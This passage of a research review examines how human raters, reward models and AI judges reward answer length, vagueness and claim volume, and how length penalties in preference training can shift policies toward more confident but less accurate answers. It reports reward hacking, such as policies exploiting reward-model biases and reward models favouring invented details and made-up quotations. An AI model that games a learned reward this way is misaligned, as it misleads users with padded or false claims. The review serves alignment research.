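The expert ratings are rough because the experts made only 200 comparisons, with about 33 involving each of the twelve kinds of answer. The errors also changed more than the answers' accuracy. In the example about stress, the flawed answers included exact quantities and names that the correct answer lacked, and this extra specificity may have partly made up for the errors.

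Wu and Aji's experiment compares answers of roughly the same length that contain different amounts of false content. It doesn't isolate the effect of claim volume, because its shorter answers have both fewer words and fewer claims. No experiment on human votes seems to add true or false claims while keeping length fixed, or to run the filler test with both answers padded equally.

### Expertise, sources or the type of question

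Wu and Aji's results suggest that the kind of rater matters, since experts and crowd workers judged answers from the same set. However, the questions were chosen to need no special knowledge, so the experts may have been more careful rather than better informed. They spent about two minutes on each comparison, while crowd workers only had to wait 20 seconds before submitting a vote.

Education alone doesn't remove the preference for length. Of the users on Scale AI's leaderboard, 88.6% had a college degree. In Hou and colleagues' study, the PhD-level annotators in ResearchQA showed the largest effect of length, 21 points. That figure may be misleading because the regression didn't control for which of the two models wrote an answer. If one model wrote answers that were both longer and better, the regression would attribute the effect of its other strengths to length.

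Access to sources is a weaker explanation. Search Arena's users also had links, and Ding and colleagues found that people rarely looked at them. Researchers may have the advantage of already knowing a cited paper, which would let them recognise when an answer misdescribes it without opening the source.

The type of question clearly affects how much length matters, but it doesn't seem to be the main reason length mattered less on SciArena than on Search Arena. In Search Arena, the coefficient for length was only 0.156 on requests to look up a fact, close to SciArena's 0.141 for all questions. Yet SciArena's users seldom ask for single facts, and more than 80% of their questions ask for an explanation of a concept, the state of a field or its open problems. If question type were the main difference, SciArena's coefficient should have been higher.

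I think that researchers' knowledge explains much of the contrast over citations, and that SciArena's uniform format explains some of the contrast over length. Testing this would require showing the same SciArena pairs to members of the public.

### When a preference for detail is reasonable

The votes give some support to the view that preferring a fuller answer can be sensible. In Search Arena, voters' preference for longer answers was weakest for factual lookups, where extra text is least useful. If voters rewarded length indiscriminately, that preference would be equally strong for every type of question.

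Miroyan and colleagues also compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search on the ordinary Chatbot Arena, where users saw no inline citations. Across all questions, the two versions did about equally well, with 143 votes for search, 156 for no search and 245 ties. On factual lookups, users significantly preferred the version with search (p = .012). They must have been responding to something in the text, which could have been better facts or the appearance of precision.

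Researchers value detail too. Zhao and colleagues examined 200 votes involving OpenAI's o3, then the top model on SciArena, and attributed its success partly to fuller explanations of cited papers and broader coverage. Lack of detail was one of five common faults in a separate sample of poor answers.

One of their examples shows how hard it is to tell useful detail from detail that only looks good. Two answers cite the same study of how many meanings children's words have. Claude Opus 4's answer says the growth pattern changes at about 31 months of age, while o3's says about 32 months and adds how the study measured meanings. The researchers praise o3's extra detail but don't mention that the ages differ. Both ages may be fair roundings, but a reader would have to open the cited study to check.

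Wu and Aji's separate ratings for accuracy and helpfulness are the strongest evidence against the explanation that raters prefer long answers because they are more helpful. Experts gave long correct answers 1180 for accuracy and short correct answers 1040, though neither contained an error. Crowd workers showed a smaller gap, 1056 to 963. Extra information should make an answer more helpful, and the experts did rate the long answers much higher for helpfulness, but it shouldn't make an answer more accurate. Some raters may have treated omissions as inaccuracies, but the result is also consistent with fuller answers seeming more likely to be true.

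Citation counts can't show whether voters reward claim volume, because an answer can give five links for one claim or make ten claims with no links. Researchers could learn more from existing votes by counting the true and false claims in each answer and adding both counts to the regression alongside length. The result would still be a correlation, and it couldn't distinguish voters who go by the number of claims from those who miss the errors.

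## What reward models and AI judges reward

Reward models are easier to experiment on than people because a model can score thousands of versions of the same answer. This lets researchers run counterfactual tests, in which they change only one feature of an answer, such as its length, and measure how much the score changes.

### Rewriting an answer twice

A cruder method is to compare the average scores of the long and short answers in a sample. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) calls this the naive estimate. Long answers usually differ from short ones in other ways too. If careful writers tend to write more, the naive estimate of length's effect also includes the effect of care. A regression on votes has the same problem when it leaves out a feature.

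RATE instead has a language model, GPT-4o, rewrite each answer to be longer or shorter and "change nothing else". GPT-4o made other changes anyway, such as correcting typos. To test how much this matters, Reber and colleagues added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel and asked GPT-4o to make them begin with a consonant. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, and it stayed at −5.6 when GPT-4o rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again. Comparing the two rewrites, neither of which has typos, correctly shows that the opening letter makes no difference, whereas comparing the original with the first rewrite mixes in the effect of correcting the typos.

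For length, the calculation is

effect of length = score(longer rewrite) − score(shorter rewrite)

The method compares the score of a rewrite of the original answer with the score of a rewrite of that rewrite, and doesn't use the original's score. Reber and colleagues prove that this gives the right result on average if the side effects of rewriting don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score adds to the effect of everything else.

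The paper prints eight randomly sampled answers from ELI5, a dataset of explanations written for lay readers, with scores from the reward model ArmoRM. The averages below are calculated from those eight answers.

| Comparison | Average advantage of the longer version |
|---|---|
| Long originals against short originals | 0.014 |
| Each original against its first rewrite | 0.019 |
| First rewrite against second rewrite | 0.002 |

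Eight answers are far too few for a reliable estimate, but they show how the estimates can differ. One short answer about solid-state drives was a run-on list with careless capitalization. Lengthening it raised its score from 0.134 to 0.174, and shortening it again lowered the score only to 0.163, so most of the gain apparently came from tidying the writing.

On the full datasets, the naive method also gave much larger estimates of length's effect than RATE did. Reber and colleagues suggest that reward models' length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation.

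However, the first assumption is doubtful for length. GPT-4o has to add something to lengthen an answer, such as repetition, an example or a new claim, and remove something to shorten it. These changes depend on the direction of the rewrite, so they don't cancel out. RATE therefore measures the effect of length together with that of any claims GPT-4o adds.

### Longer answers and vaguer ones

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used the same double rewriting to compare four open reward models and three AI judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) with people. The study had 100 pairs of answers for each of five features, including length and vagueness, and three people judged each pair.

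The reward models gave the longer answer a higher score in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. A scorer that ignored length would choose the longer answer about half the time, so more of the gap comes from people disliking the added text than from reward models scoring it higher. This fits the small effects that Reber and colleagues found.

The human figure seems odd because the questions came from Chatbot Arena, where longer answers tend to win. The likely explanation is that naturally long answers usually contain more information, whereas GPT-4o had lengthened these on request. People may want the information that normally comes with length. The study's raters also had to justify each choice in writing and could judge at most three pairs, so they may have read more carefully than ordinary Arena voters.

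Human raters often disagreed about length. Judging by the reported agreement rate, all three agreed on only about one in six of the pairs with a clear majority. The overall tendency to prefer shorter answers is fairly clear, but a single vote often decided the result for a pair.

The test also did not separate length from the number of claims. In a sample pair of answers about the benefits of exercise, the short one lists better cardiovascular health, stronger muscles and less stress. The long one adds kinds of exercise, a minimum of 30 minutes a day and a mention of the hormone cortisol.

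The vagueness test comes closer to testing claim volume. GPT-4o was asked to write one answer that touched on many points without detail and another, of roughly the same length, that went deeper into the most relevant point. Each pair therefore compares many broad claims with a few specific ones. For example, a vague answer about exercise says that it helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health and enhances well-being, while the specific one explains how exercise reduces visceral fat.

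Reward models scored the vague answer higher in about 61% of pairs. Their preferences differed from the human majority's in more than half of pairs, so their agreement with people was no better than chance. The AI judges' preferences also differed most from people's on length and vagueness.

These results call for caution. The questions were about research on language processing, so three of the paper's authors acted as the human raters, and they knew what the study was for. In an example that Bharadwaj and colleagues quote from the test, the vague answer is also a list with a label on each item. Reward models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time in their separate test of formatting, so some of the apparent preference for breadth may be a preference for lists. Bharadwaj and colleagues also didn't count the claims or check their accuracy.

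### What the training data explains

All four reward models were trained on Skywork's public collection of preference pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of these pairs for imbalances that the models could have learned. When only one of the two answers was a list, the list was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, the answer with jargon was preferred 54.4% of the time.

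They give no such percentages for length or vagueness. Each feature's correlation with the training labels was about the same as its correlation with people's choices between the rewritten answers. People leaned towards the shorter rewrites, so longer answers winning more often in the training data probably doesn't explain why the reward models lean towards longer ones.

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements are harder to falsify and so lose fewer points when people label the data. They don't test this explanation, but it would fit the problem of limited checking. A rater can look up whether exercise lowers a particular risk by a stated amount, but no check could refute the claim that it "supports health". Answers made of such claims could do well even with conscientious raters.

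The researchers also tested a remedy by having GPT-4o add an unwanted feature, such as length or vagueness, to the losing answer in training pairs, then training the reward models further on those pairs. After 1,000 such pairs for length, the models chose the longer answer about 45% of the time instead of 60%. But they did not clearly get better at picking the answers people liked. Their disagreement with people fell by only 3.4 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 17.8 to a rise of 11.0. The remedy worked better for vagueness, where disagreement fell by 22.7 points.

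### When padding costs points

Length can also lower an answer's score. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, because a solution can be made longer without changing its final answer. A small Llama model solved each problem many times, and the researchers picked one correct and one incorrect solution per problem. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then padded the correct solutions with more explanation and context, to an average of 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

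| Reward model | Correct solution concise | Correct solution padded | Padded, after removing the length direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, couldn't distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones of similar length. Its 83.7% accuracy when only the correct solutions were padded came from a preference for length. It would probably also score a padded wrong solution above a concise correct one, but Fein and colleagues didn't test padded wrong solutions.

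The four newer models moved in the opposite direction. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overcorrect. These models still usually preferred the correct solution, but padding made them choose the wrong one more often. AllenAI-Llama-8B's share of wrong choices rose from 18.8% to 43.8%.

Some of this penalty may be deserved. A small model that expands a solution to nearly three times its length can introduce confusing or mistaken steps, and the paper doesn't report checking the padded solutions. A reader who wanted an answer to a school problem might also reasonably prefer 171 words to 477, but not if the shorter answer were wrong.

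### Removing a direction from the activations

The last column of the table comes from a method that changes a reward model without retraining it. A reward model turns an answer into lists of numbers called activations, and its last layer turns the final list into a score. Fein and colleagues collected these final activations for padded and concise correct solutions to the same problems. They subtracted the concise average from the padded average and scaled the result to length 1, which gives a direction p in the space of activations.

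For a new answer with activations h, the product p·h measures how far the answer points in the padded direction. The method subtracts that part:

h′ = h − (p·h)p

Every answer now has a zero component along p, and the last layer computes the score from the remaining components. If length affected the score mainly through p, most of its effect should disappear.

Accuracy on padded solutions rose significantly for three of the four newer models, while accuracy on concise solutions hardly changed. DeBERTa fell back to slightly below chance. Average accuracy across the five models on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

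The method cannot show whether a reward model responds to words or to claims, because the direction captures whatever usually distinguishes padded solutions from concise ones, including length, extra steps, repetition and a more explanatory tone.

On RewardBench 2, the newer models' scores correlated positively with length, from 0.27 to 0.47, even though the same models penalised padding in mathematics. These correlations don't control for the prompt, and some prompts may attract answers that are both longer and better. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 answers to each of several hundred everyday prompts, the average absolute correlation within a prompt was only 0.10 across the five models. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the answers also differed, but Reber and colleagues' argument would predict this drop.

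### Longer, or more informative?

Fein and colleagues endorse a 2025 analysis by Hu and colleagues that divides length bias into the desirability of an answer and the amount of information it carries. On this view, a longer answer may win because it is more informative, so a simple correlation between length and preference describes the bias poorly.

A length penalty corrects a scorer that rewards empty words, but if the scorer rewards information, the penalty lowers the scores of answers that tell the reader more. The overcorrection in the mathematics test may be an example. A scorer that rewards information may still reward false claims, however, since these can seem informative too.

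In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) came across both kinds of extra material without looking for either. They trained a language model, or "explainer", to propose reasons why a reward model had scored one answer above another. They tested each reason by adding the feature it named to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. A reason passed if the lower-scoring answer's score rose and the higher-scoring answer's score fell. For the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, about 45% of the best explainer's proposals passed.

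From 50 pairs, He and colleagues proposed six possible biases of this reward model, two of which concern claim volume. Their example is a question about how accurate an updated model will be, where the plain answer is "around 70%".

- "Verbosity padding" repeats the figure in a second sentence, which adds words but no new claim.
- "Scope broadening" adds that one could also consider precision and recall, which is a filler claim.

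A good test of filler would make each kind of edit to the same answer, adding the same number of words each time. He and colleagues don't report that comparison or how many points each bias is worth. Their evidence is also mixed, because they found that the same reward model has a broader preference for plain answers without unnecessary commentary or digression. Whether extra material helps probably depends on the question.

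### Do false additions lower the score?

None of these tests deliberately added false claims to an answer. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has a factual accuracy section with 475 questions from real users. Each question comes with four answers, only one of them accurate, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Some of the inaccurate answers contain ordinary mistakes, and others come from models that Malik and colleagues told to make subtle factual errors.

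Among the 21 highest-ranked scorers, accuracy on these questions ranged from 67.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as an AI judge, to 87.2% for LMUnit, a model built for judging. Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the reward models in the mathematics test, reached 84.6%. These 2025 scorers therefore usually put an accurate answer first, but even the best put an inaccurate one first on about one question in eight.

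The test probably makes the task look easier than it is. Two language models judged whether each answer was accurate, and Malik and colleagues kept an answer only if both agreed. An answer with an error that both models missed would have counted as accurate, and answers in which only one model noticed an error were dropped. The results also don't show how many claims each answer made or how many were false. A scorer could do well by recognising only the answers that are badly wrong.

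*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) presents a way to see where in an answer a reward model's score changes. Standard training uses only the score at the end of an answer, and the earlier scores are mostly noise. Nikulkov, a researcher at Meta, added two terms to the training objective so that the score after each token (a word or part of a word) predicts the final score. A sudden drop then points to the words that caused it.

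In one of the examples, the question is what the capital of Italy is, and "Rome" alone gets the highest score. Adding the false claim that Rome is also known as the City of Love lowers the score, as does adding "GA", which changes the answer to a town in the US state of Georgia. Adding the true claim that Rome is also known as the Eternal City lowers the score too, though the score then partly recovers. The drop after a false addition could therefore be a penalty for saying more than the question required. The recovery is better evidence that truth matters, because Nikulkov reports it only for the true addition.

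In another example, the answer lists the first ten Fibonacci numbers but gives 10 in place of 8. The score drops sharply at the error and then recovers somewhat as correct numbers follow. Later correct items may partly offset the error, which would favour long answers with a few mistakes. But each score is a forecast of the final one, so the score may have risen only because the earlier drop allowed for further errors that didn't occur. Both examples are single illustrations with errors that are easy to recognise.

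Fein and colleagues tested the effect of expressing doubt by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers and comparing them with plainly stated wrong ones. On average, the five reward models chose the correct answer 22.6 percentage points less often than when it was stated as directly as the wrong one. When both answers were wrong, all five significantly preferred the direct one. An answer that flags its doubtful claims can therefore score worse than one that states them all confidently.

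### One false claim among many

A scorer may react to an error that makes up most of an answer, but in a long answer it may miss the error or let the rest of the answer outweigh it. The closest evidence comes from ProcessBench, a test in which a model must find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution or report that there is none. ProcessBench scores each model by the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones.

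Nikulkov's 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 23.7 out of 100 when trained on the general Skywork preferences and 44.9 when trained on mathematical solutions labelled only by whether the final answer was right. A much larger model, trained on labels for every step, scored 78.3. General preference data seems to teach a reward model little about which step is false. Mathematics is a special case, though, because one wrong step usually makes the later steps wrong too, while a wrong date in a biography doesn't affect the other claims. A reward model could also lower its score for a flawed solution without locating the flaw.

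Even a scorer that reliably penalises errors can favour the answer with more of them. Suppose each true claim adds t points and each false one subtracts f. In the earlier example, answer B (nine true claims and three false) then beats answer A (four true claims) by

(9t − 3f) − 4t = 5t − 3f

so it wins whenever f is less than about 1.7t. A test with one false suffix can show that f is greater than zero, but not how it compares with t. The GPT-4 judge in Wu and Aji's experiment, for example, sometimes found the errors in a long answer but gave them too little weight.

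Researchers could test whether a scorer adds up claims or averages them by making one claim false in a four-claim answer and one in a twelve-claim answer, changing only a name or a date so that length and style stay the same. The scorer is adding if both scores fall equally, and averaging if the longer answer's score falls about a third as far. An averaging scorer doesn't reward a policy for adding claims that are only as accurate as the rest, but an adding scorer does, as long as the true claims raise the score more than the false ones lower it.

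## Training against a learned reward, and correcting it for length

Slight preferences in a reward model matter much more once a policy trains against it. The policy generates the answers being scored, so training shifts it towards whichever answers score higher, even if the margin is small. Most attempts to limit this have targeted length, which developers can measure without reading the answer.

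### How a small preference grows

The usual training objective, the average reward minus τ times the KL divergence from the reference model, has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best policy is

π(answer) ∝ π_ref(answer) × exp(r(answer) / τ)

Here π_ref(answer) is the probability that the reference model writes the answer, r is the reward, and ∝ means the results are rescaled to sum to 1. Many papers write β instead of τ.

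Suppose the reference model has only two answers to a prompt, one short and one long, and writes each half the time. The reward model scores the long one 0.2 points higher, so under the Bradley-Terry model raters would prefer it 55% of the time. The optimal policy's odds of writing the long answer are exp(0.2/τ) to 1.

| τ | Odds of the long answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |
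| 0.12 | 5.3 to 1 | 84% |
| 0.04 | 148 to 1 | 99.3% |
| 0.02 | about 22,000 to 1 | 99.995% |

At τ = 1, the optimal policy writes the long answer exactly as often as raters would choose it. But several of the experiments below use values between 0.02 and 0.12, at which a 55–45 preference for the long answer leads the optimal policy to write it most of the time or almost always. Actual training usually stops well short of the optimum. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving τ.

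The formula uses only the total score, so if an answer gains more from its extra true claims than it loses for its false ones, training amplifies its lead as it would any other.

Training also increases features that merely accompany the rewarded one. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, work out a case in which the features of the reference model's answers follow a joint normal distribution. Applied to a reward model that adds k points per word and ignores claims, their result gives

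- increase in average length = k × Var(length) / τ
- increase in average number of claims = k × Cov(length, claims) / τ

Suppose k is 0.001, τ is 0.04, length has a standard deviation of 50 words, the number of claims has a standard deviation of 4, and the correlation between them is 0.8 (all invented values). Training then adds about 62 words and 4 claims to the average answer. A rise in claim volume after training therefore doesn't show that the reward model favours claims.

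Developers often train in rounds. In each round, the policy writes new answers, a reward model labels them, and the policy trains on the new pairs. If each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference, the odds multiply. Three rounds at τ = 0.12 produce odds of 148 to 1, the same as one round at 0.04. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) observed this kind of drift in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*. They had GPT-4o infer which features, such as conciseness or vividness, influenced each model's preferences, and the mix of features moved further from the original mix with each round.

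### How much of the early gains came from length

By 2023, researchers knew that preference training made answers longer, but they mostly treated this as a side effect. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement the added length explained. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on three sets of preferences.

| Preference data | Answer length before and after training (tokens) | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, ordinary reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
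|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, human raters | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack, upvotes on technical answers | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD, automatically generated preferences | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

To separate out the effect of length, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into bands of 20 tokens and compared the rewards before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 points overall but by only 0.02 within bands, about 2% of the overall gain. That percentage is unreliable because the answers from before and after training barely overlapped in length. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer, the gain within bands was still only 15% of the overall gain.

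The last column comes from a policy that never used a reward model. Its reward was

1 − |length / L − 1|

where L is a target length, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT. Against the model they started from, policies trained this way won about as often as policies trained on learned rewards.

AI judges decided these contests and may favour long answers themselves, but that can't be the whole explanation. When Singhal and colleagues took the longest of eight answers from the starting model on WebGPT, the answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time. The policy trained on length won 56% of the time with only 118 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to become more descriptive to write more. More description would probably mean more claims, but they didn't count claims.

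Much of the bias was already in the reward models. WebGPT's raters preferred the longer answer in only 55.7% of pairs, yet the reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72 among answers to the same prompt. This can happen because a reward model gives the same answer the same score every time. If length is the main pattern it has learned, it will rank most pairs by length, even though raters only slightly favored longer answers.

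Singhal and colleagues removed training pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On WebGPT, this eliminated the reward model's positive correlation with length but reduced its accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. On Stack, accuracy also fell, but the resulting policy beat the ordinary one 57% of the time with answers of 148 tokens instead of 257. Length had therefore obscured a useful signal in Stack, while the reward model could learn little besides length from WebGPT.

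### Length inflation in recent training

These results are old and come from a small model, and some newer reward models penalise length too much, but answers can still grow a great deal in training. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They call the resulting growth in answer length "length inflation".

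They then repeated the training with a corrected reward:

corrected reward = R × 1 / (1 + α × length / average length in the group)

R is the reward model's score converted to a number between 0 and 1. α (set to 0.33) controls the strength of the correction. The table shows benchmark scores, with the average number of tokens per answer in brackets.

| Model and benchmark | Before training | Ordinary GRPO | Corrected reward |
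|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Arena-Hard-Auto | 77.2 (1,171) | 90.6 (2,343) | 92.8 (1,178) |
| Qwen3-8B, AlpacaEval | 50.2 (778) | 53.5 (1,670) | 55.8 (765) |
| Qwen3-4B, Arena-Hard-Auto | 66.6 (1,139) | 85.8 (2,374) | 85.9 (1,377) |
| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval | 40.1 (737) | 33.9 (1,993) | 44.1 (859) |

The larger model's Arena-Hard-Auto answers doubled in length under ordinary training, but training with the corrected reward produced a slightly higher score with almost no increase in length. The extra thousand or so tokens were therefore unnecessary for the improvement, at least as scored by these benchmarks' AI judges.

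Li and colleagues didn't count the claims in these answers or check their accuracy, so the results don't show whether either changed. An answer of 1,178 tokens can contain more claims than one of 1,171 if the policy has replaced hedges and explanations with true or invented claims.

Lamparth and colleagues describe a 2026 audit of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model that Li and colleagues used. The auditors rewrote answers without changing their length and compared the reward model's scores with a strong language model's judgements. The reward model gave higher scores to versions with invented supporting details or a made-up quotation from a named official, while the language model rated both kinds lower. A length correction leaves that incentive in place. The auditors caution that a policy need not learn every bias of its reward model. If a policy did learn this bias, its answers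 could gain false claims without getting longer.

### What each correction assumes

The simplest correction subtracts a penalty from the reward:

corrected reward = r − λ × length

A penalty of λ per token is right if the reward model overvalues every token by that amount. The penalty is the same for a token in a useful fact as for one in a repetition, so using it assumes that length carries no information the reward should keep. In the normal-distribution example, the penalty would reduce the number of claims by λ × Cov(length, claims) / τ, whether the claims were true or false.

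A subtracted penalty also lets the policy earn reward by being brief. Li and colleagues found that the policy quickly shortened its answers and its task reward fell at every penalty strength they tried. Their correction multiplies the reward by a length-based factor, so a poor answer gains little from being short. Halving an answer of average length adds about 0.10 to a score of 0.9 but only 0.01 to a score of 0.1. Their method still assumes that good answers to the same prompt need roughly the same number of words.

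Length-regularised DPO, which Park and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies the same idea without a reward model. DPO treats τ × log(π(answer) / π_ref(answer)) as the answer's implicit reward. Call this quantity m. Subtracting α per token from the reward turns the loss for each pair into

−log sigmoid(m(chosen) − m(rejected) + α × (length of chosen − length of rejected))

If the chosen answer is longer, the new term already accounts for part of its win, and the policy learns less from the pair. For example, if α = 0.01 and the answers differ by 100 tokens, a pair in which the shorter answer won has 2.7 times as much influence at the start of training as one in which the longer answer won. The new term makes the same assumption about information as a subtracted penalty, because α doesn't depend on what the words say.

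Lamparth and colleagues report that the penalty lowered the win rate from about 56% to about 45% on a summarisation task, one of Park and colleagues' settings. In 11 of 12 penalised settings, length still explained 19% to 37% of the variation in implicit reward among the trained policy's own answers.

ODIN, also from 2024, gives the reward model two outputs, or heads:

r(answer) = quality head + length head

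Training makes the sum of the quality and length heads' outputs predict the votes while pushing the quality head's correlation with length towards zero. Developers then discard the length head and train the policy on the quality head alone. This assumes that quality and length are uncorrelated. If the better answers in the training data are longer because they contain more useful facts, some of the credit for those facts goes to the length head and is discarded with it.

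A 2025 method by Bu and colleagues keeps the length head but varies its weight by prompt, on the more plausible assumption that some questions need longer answers than others. In a single training run, an AI judge preferred the policy trained with this method in 37% of comparisons and the policy trained on the uncorrected reward in 28%, with the rest ties. Answers averaged 228 tokens with the method and 261 without it.

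Length-controlled win rates correct the evaluation instead of the training. The version used in AlpacaEval fits a logistic regression to an AI judge's choices. Leaving out a term for the difficulty of each prompt, it is

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(θ(A) − θ(B) + φ × tanh(d))

where θ is a model's strength, d is the difference in length divided by its standard deviation, and tanh keeps extreme differences from dominating. Setting the last term to zero predicts how often A would win if the answers were equally long. The method assumes that length affects the judge separately from quality. Like the regressions on human votes, it may therefore credit length with wins that extra true claims earned. And it can't detect that one of two equally long answers contains more errors.

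### Shorter, more confident and less accurate

Lamparth and colleagues tested what else changes when a penalty shortens a policy's answers. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against the Skywork reward model from the audit, subtracting λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They trained four policies at each of three values of λ, varying only the random seed.

They then asked each policy 1,000 open questions from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, and had it state how likely each answer was to be right. They also gave it 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test.

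| Measure | Before training | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of ordinary answers (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on open questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

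With the penalty at λ = 8, the policy was significantly more confident and less accurate, and its confidence was a worse guide to whether it was right. The size of the fall in accuracy is uncertain, as the 95% interval for final accuracy runs from 29% to 52%. At λ = 4, the changes pointed the same way but were mostly too small to distinguish from chance. Training without a penalty left confidence and accuracy almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the changes at λ = 8. Sycophancy, measured by how often the policy changed its answer after a user objected, showed no clear trend.

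Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. When a correction stops the policy from exploiting one feature, the policy exploits another that the reward model also favours, so the answers don't improve. The researchers suggest that the length penalty discouraged hedging, because hedges add words and reward models already tend to score confident answers higher.

That explanation fits the rise in confidence better than the fall in accuracy, because deleting "I think" from an answer doesn't make it incorrect. Accuracy fell by 15 points while confidence rose by 4, so most of the growing gap came from additional wrong answers. A penalty this strong may have damaged the policy's ability to answer in its own words, which multiple-choice questions wouldn't reveal. Lamparth and colleagues didn't test whether the reward for confidence drove the change, or whether the policy refused more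 questions.

The experiment also used a single small model and limited training answers to 256 tokens. It shows that a policy can write less and still be wrong more often, but not that every length penalty makes answers less accurate.

### Why a benchmark of fixed answers misses the problem

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a benchmark of answers that other models have already written. But the correction changes which answers the trained policy will write, and the benchmark doesn't contain those.

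Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such benchmark can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one. In their proof, the reward model's score is the sum of an answer's length, a second irrelevant feature such as confidence, and the answer's true quality. The correction removes length from the sum. The three features are uncorrelated in the benchmark's answers, so the correction appears to remove only length.

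After training, however, the correction changes average quality by −Cov(length, quality) / τ and average confidence by −Cov(length, confidence) / τ. These covariances come from the reference model's own answers, not the benchmark's. Four reference models with identical benchmark results can therefore end up in four different places:

| The reference model's longer answers are | Effect of the correction on quality | Effect on confidence |
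|---|---|---|
| Worse, and equally confident | Rises | None |
| Worse, and more confident | Rises | Falls |
| Slightly better, and more confident | Falls | Falls |
| Better, and equally confident | Falls | None |

Adding more answers of the same kind to the benchmark wouldn't help, and neither would knowing each answer's true quality. Lamparth and colleagues count any change in another irrelevant feature as substitution when quality doesn't improve, so they classify the third row as substitution even though confidence falls. In their experiment confidence rose, as expected from the formula if the model's longer answers were less confident than its shorter ones.

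The proof depends on the benchmark's answers differing from the reference model's. If they come from the reference model, researchers can estimate the outcome by weighting each answer by exp(r/τ), though a few high-scoring answers may dominate the estimate.

A better test is to train the same reference model twice, once with the original reward and once with the corrected one, and compare the resulting answers. Researchers need to measure true quality independently of the reward model, along with other features that the policy might exploit. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with a second reference model. Among 30 published corrections, they found none with enough evidence to show that it had removed one bias without shifting the policy towards another. To study claim volume, researchers would also have to count true,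 false and filler claims.

A version that takes less compute skips the training. The reference model writes many answers to each prompt, and the one the reward model scores highest is selected. Lamparth and colleagues used this method, with 64 answers per prompt, to test a published correction that subtracts the typical reward for each length. Across all prompts together, the correction cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But selection is among answers to the same prompt, and there the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. With one of the five reward models, the accuracy of the selected solutions to school mathematics problems fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

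### Correcting several features at once

If suppressing one feature can lead a policy to exploit another, it makes sense to correct several together. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, do this for length, number of paragraphs, bold text, exclamation marks and the share of an answer's words that repeat the prompt. They find the neurons in a reward model whose activity correlates most strongly with each feature and fix that activity at its median value, which affects fewer than 2% of the model's neurons. They then use the edited reward model to label preference pairs and train a chat model on those pairs with DPO.

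Shinoda and colleagues tested two chat models, each with two reward models, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Chat model | Reward model | Score with original reward | Score with edited reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | GRM | 58.50 | 59.50 |
| Llama-3-8B | FsfairX | 59.21 | 58.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | GRM | 62.78 | 63.06 |
| Gemma-2-9B | FsfairX | 59.99 | 60.39 |

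Truthfulness improved in three of the four settings, but by one point at most, and the paper gives no margins of error. TruthfulQA was also scored as a multiple-choice test, so the models didn't have to write any claims. In Lamparth and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on multiple-choice questions held steady while accuracy on open questions fell sharply. The TruthfulQA scores are therefore compatible with that result, and are weak evidence that the edited reward makes written answers more truthful.

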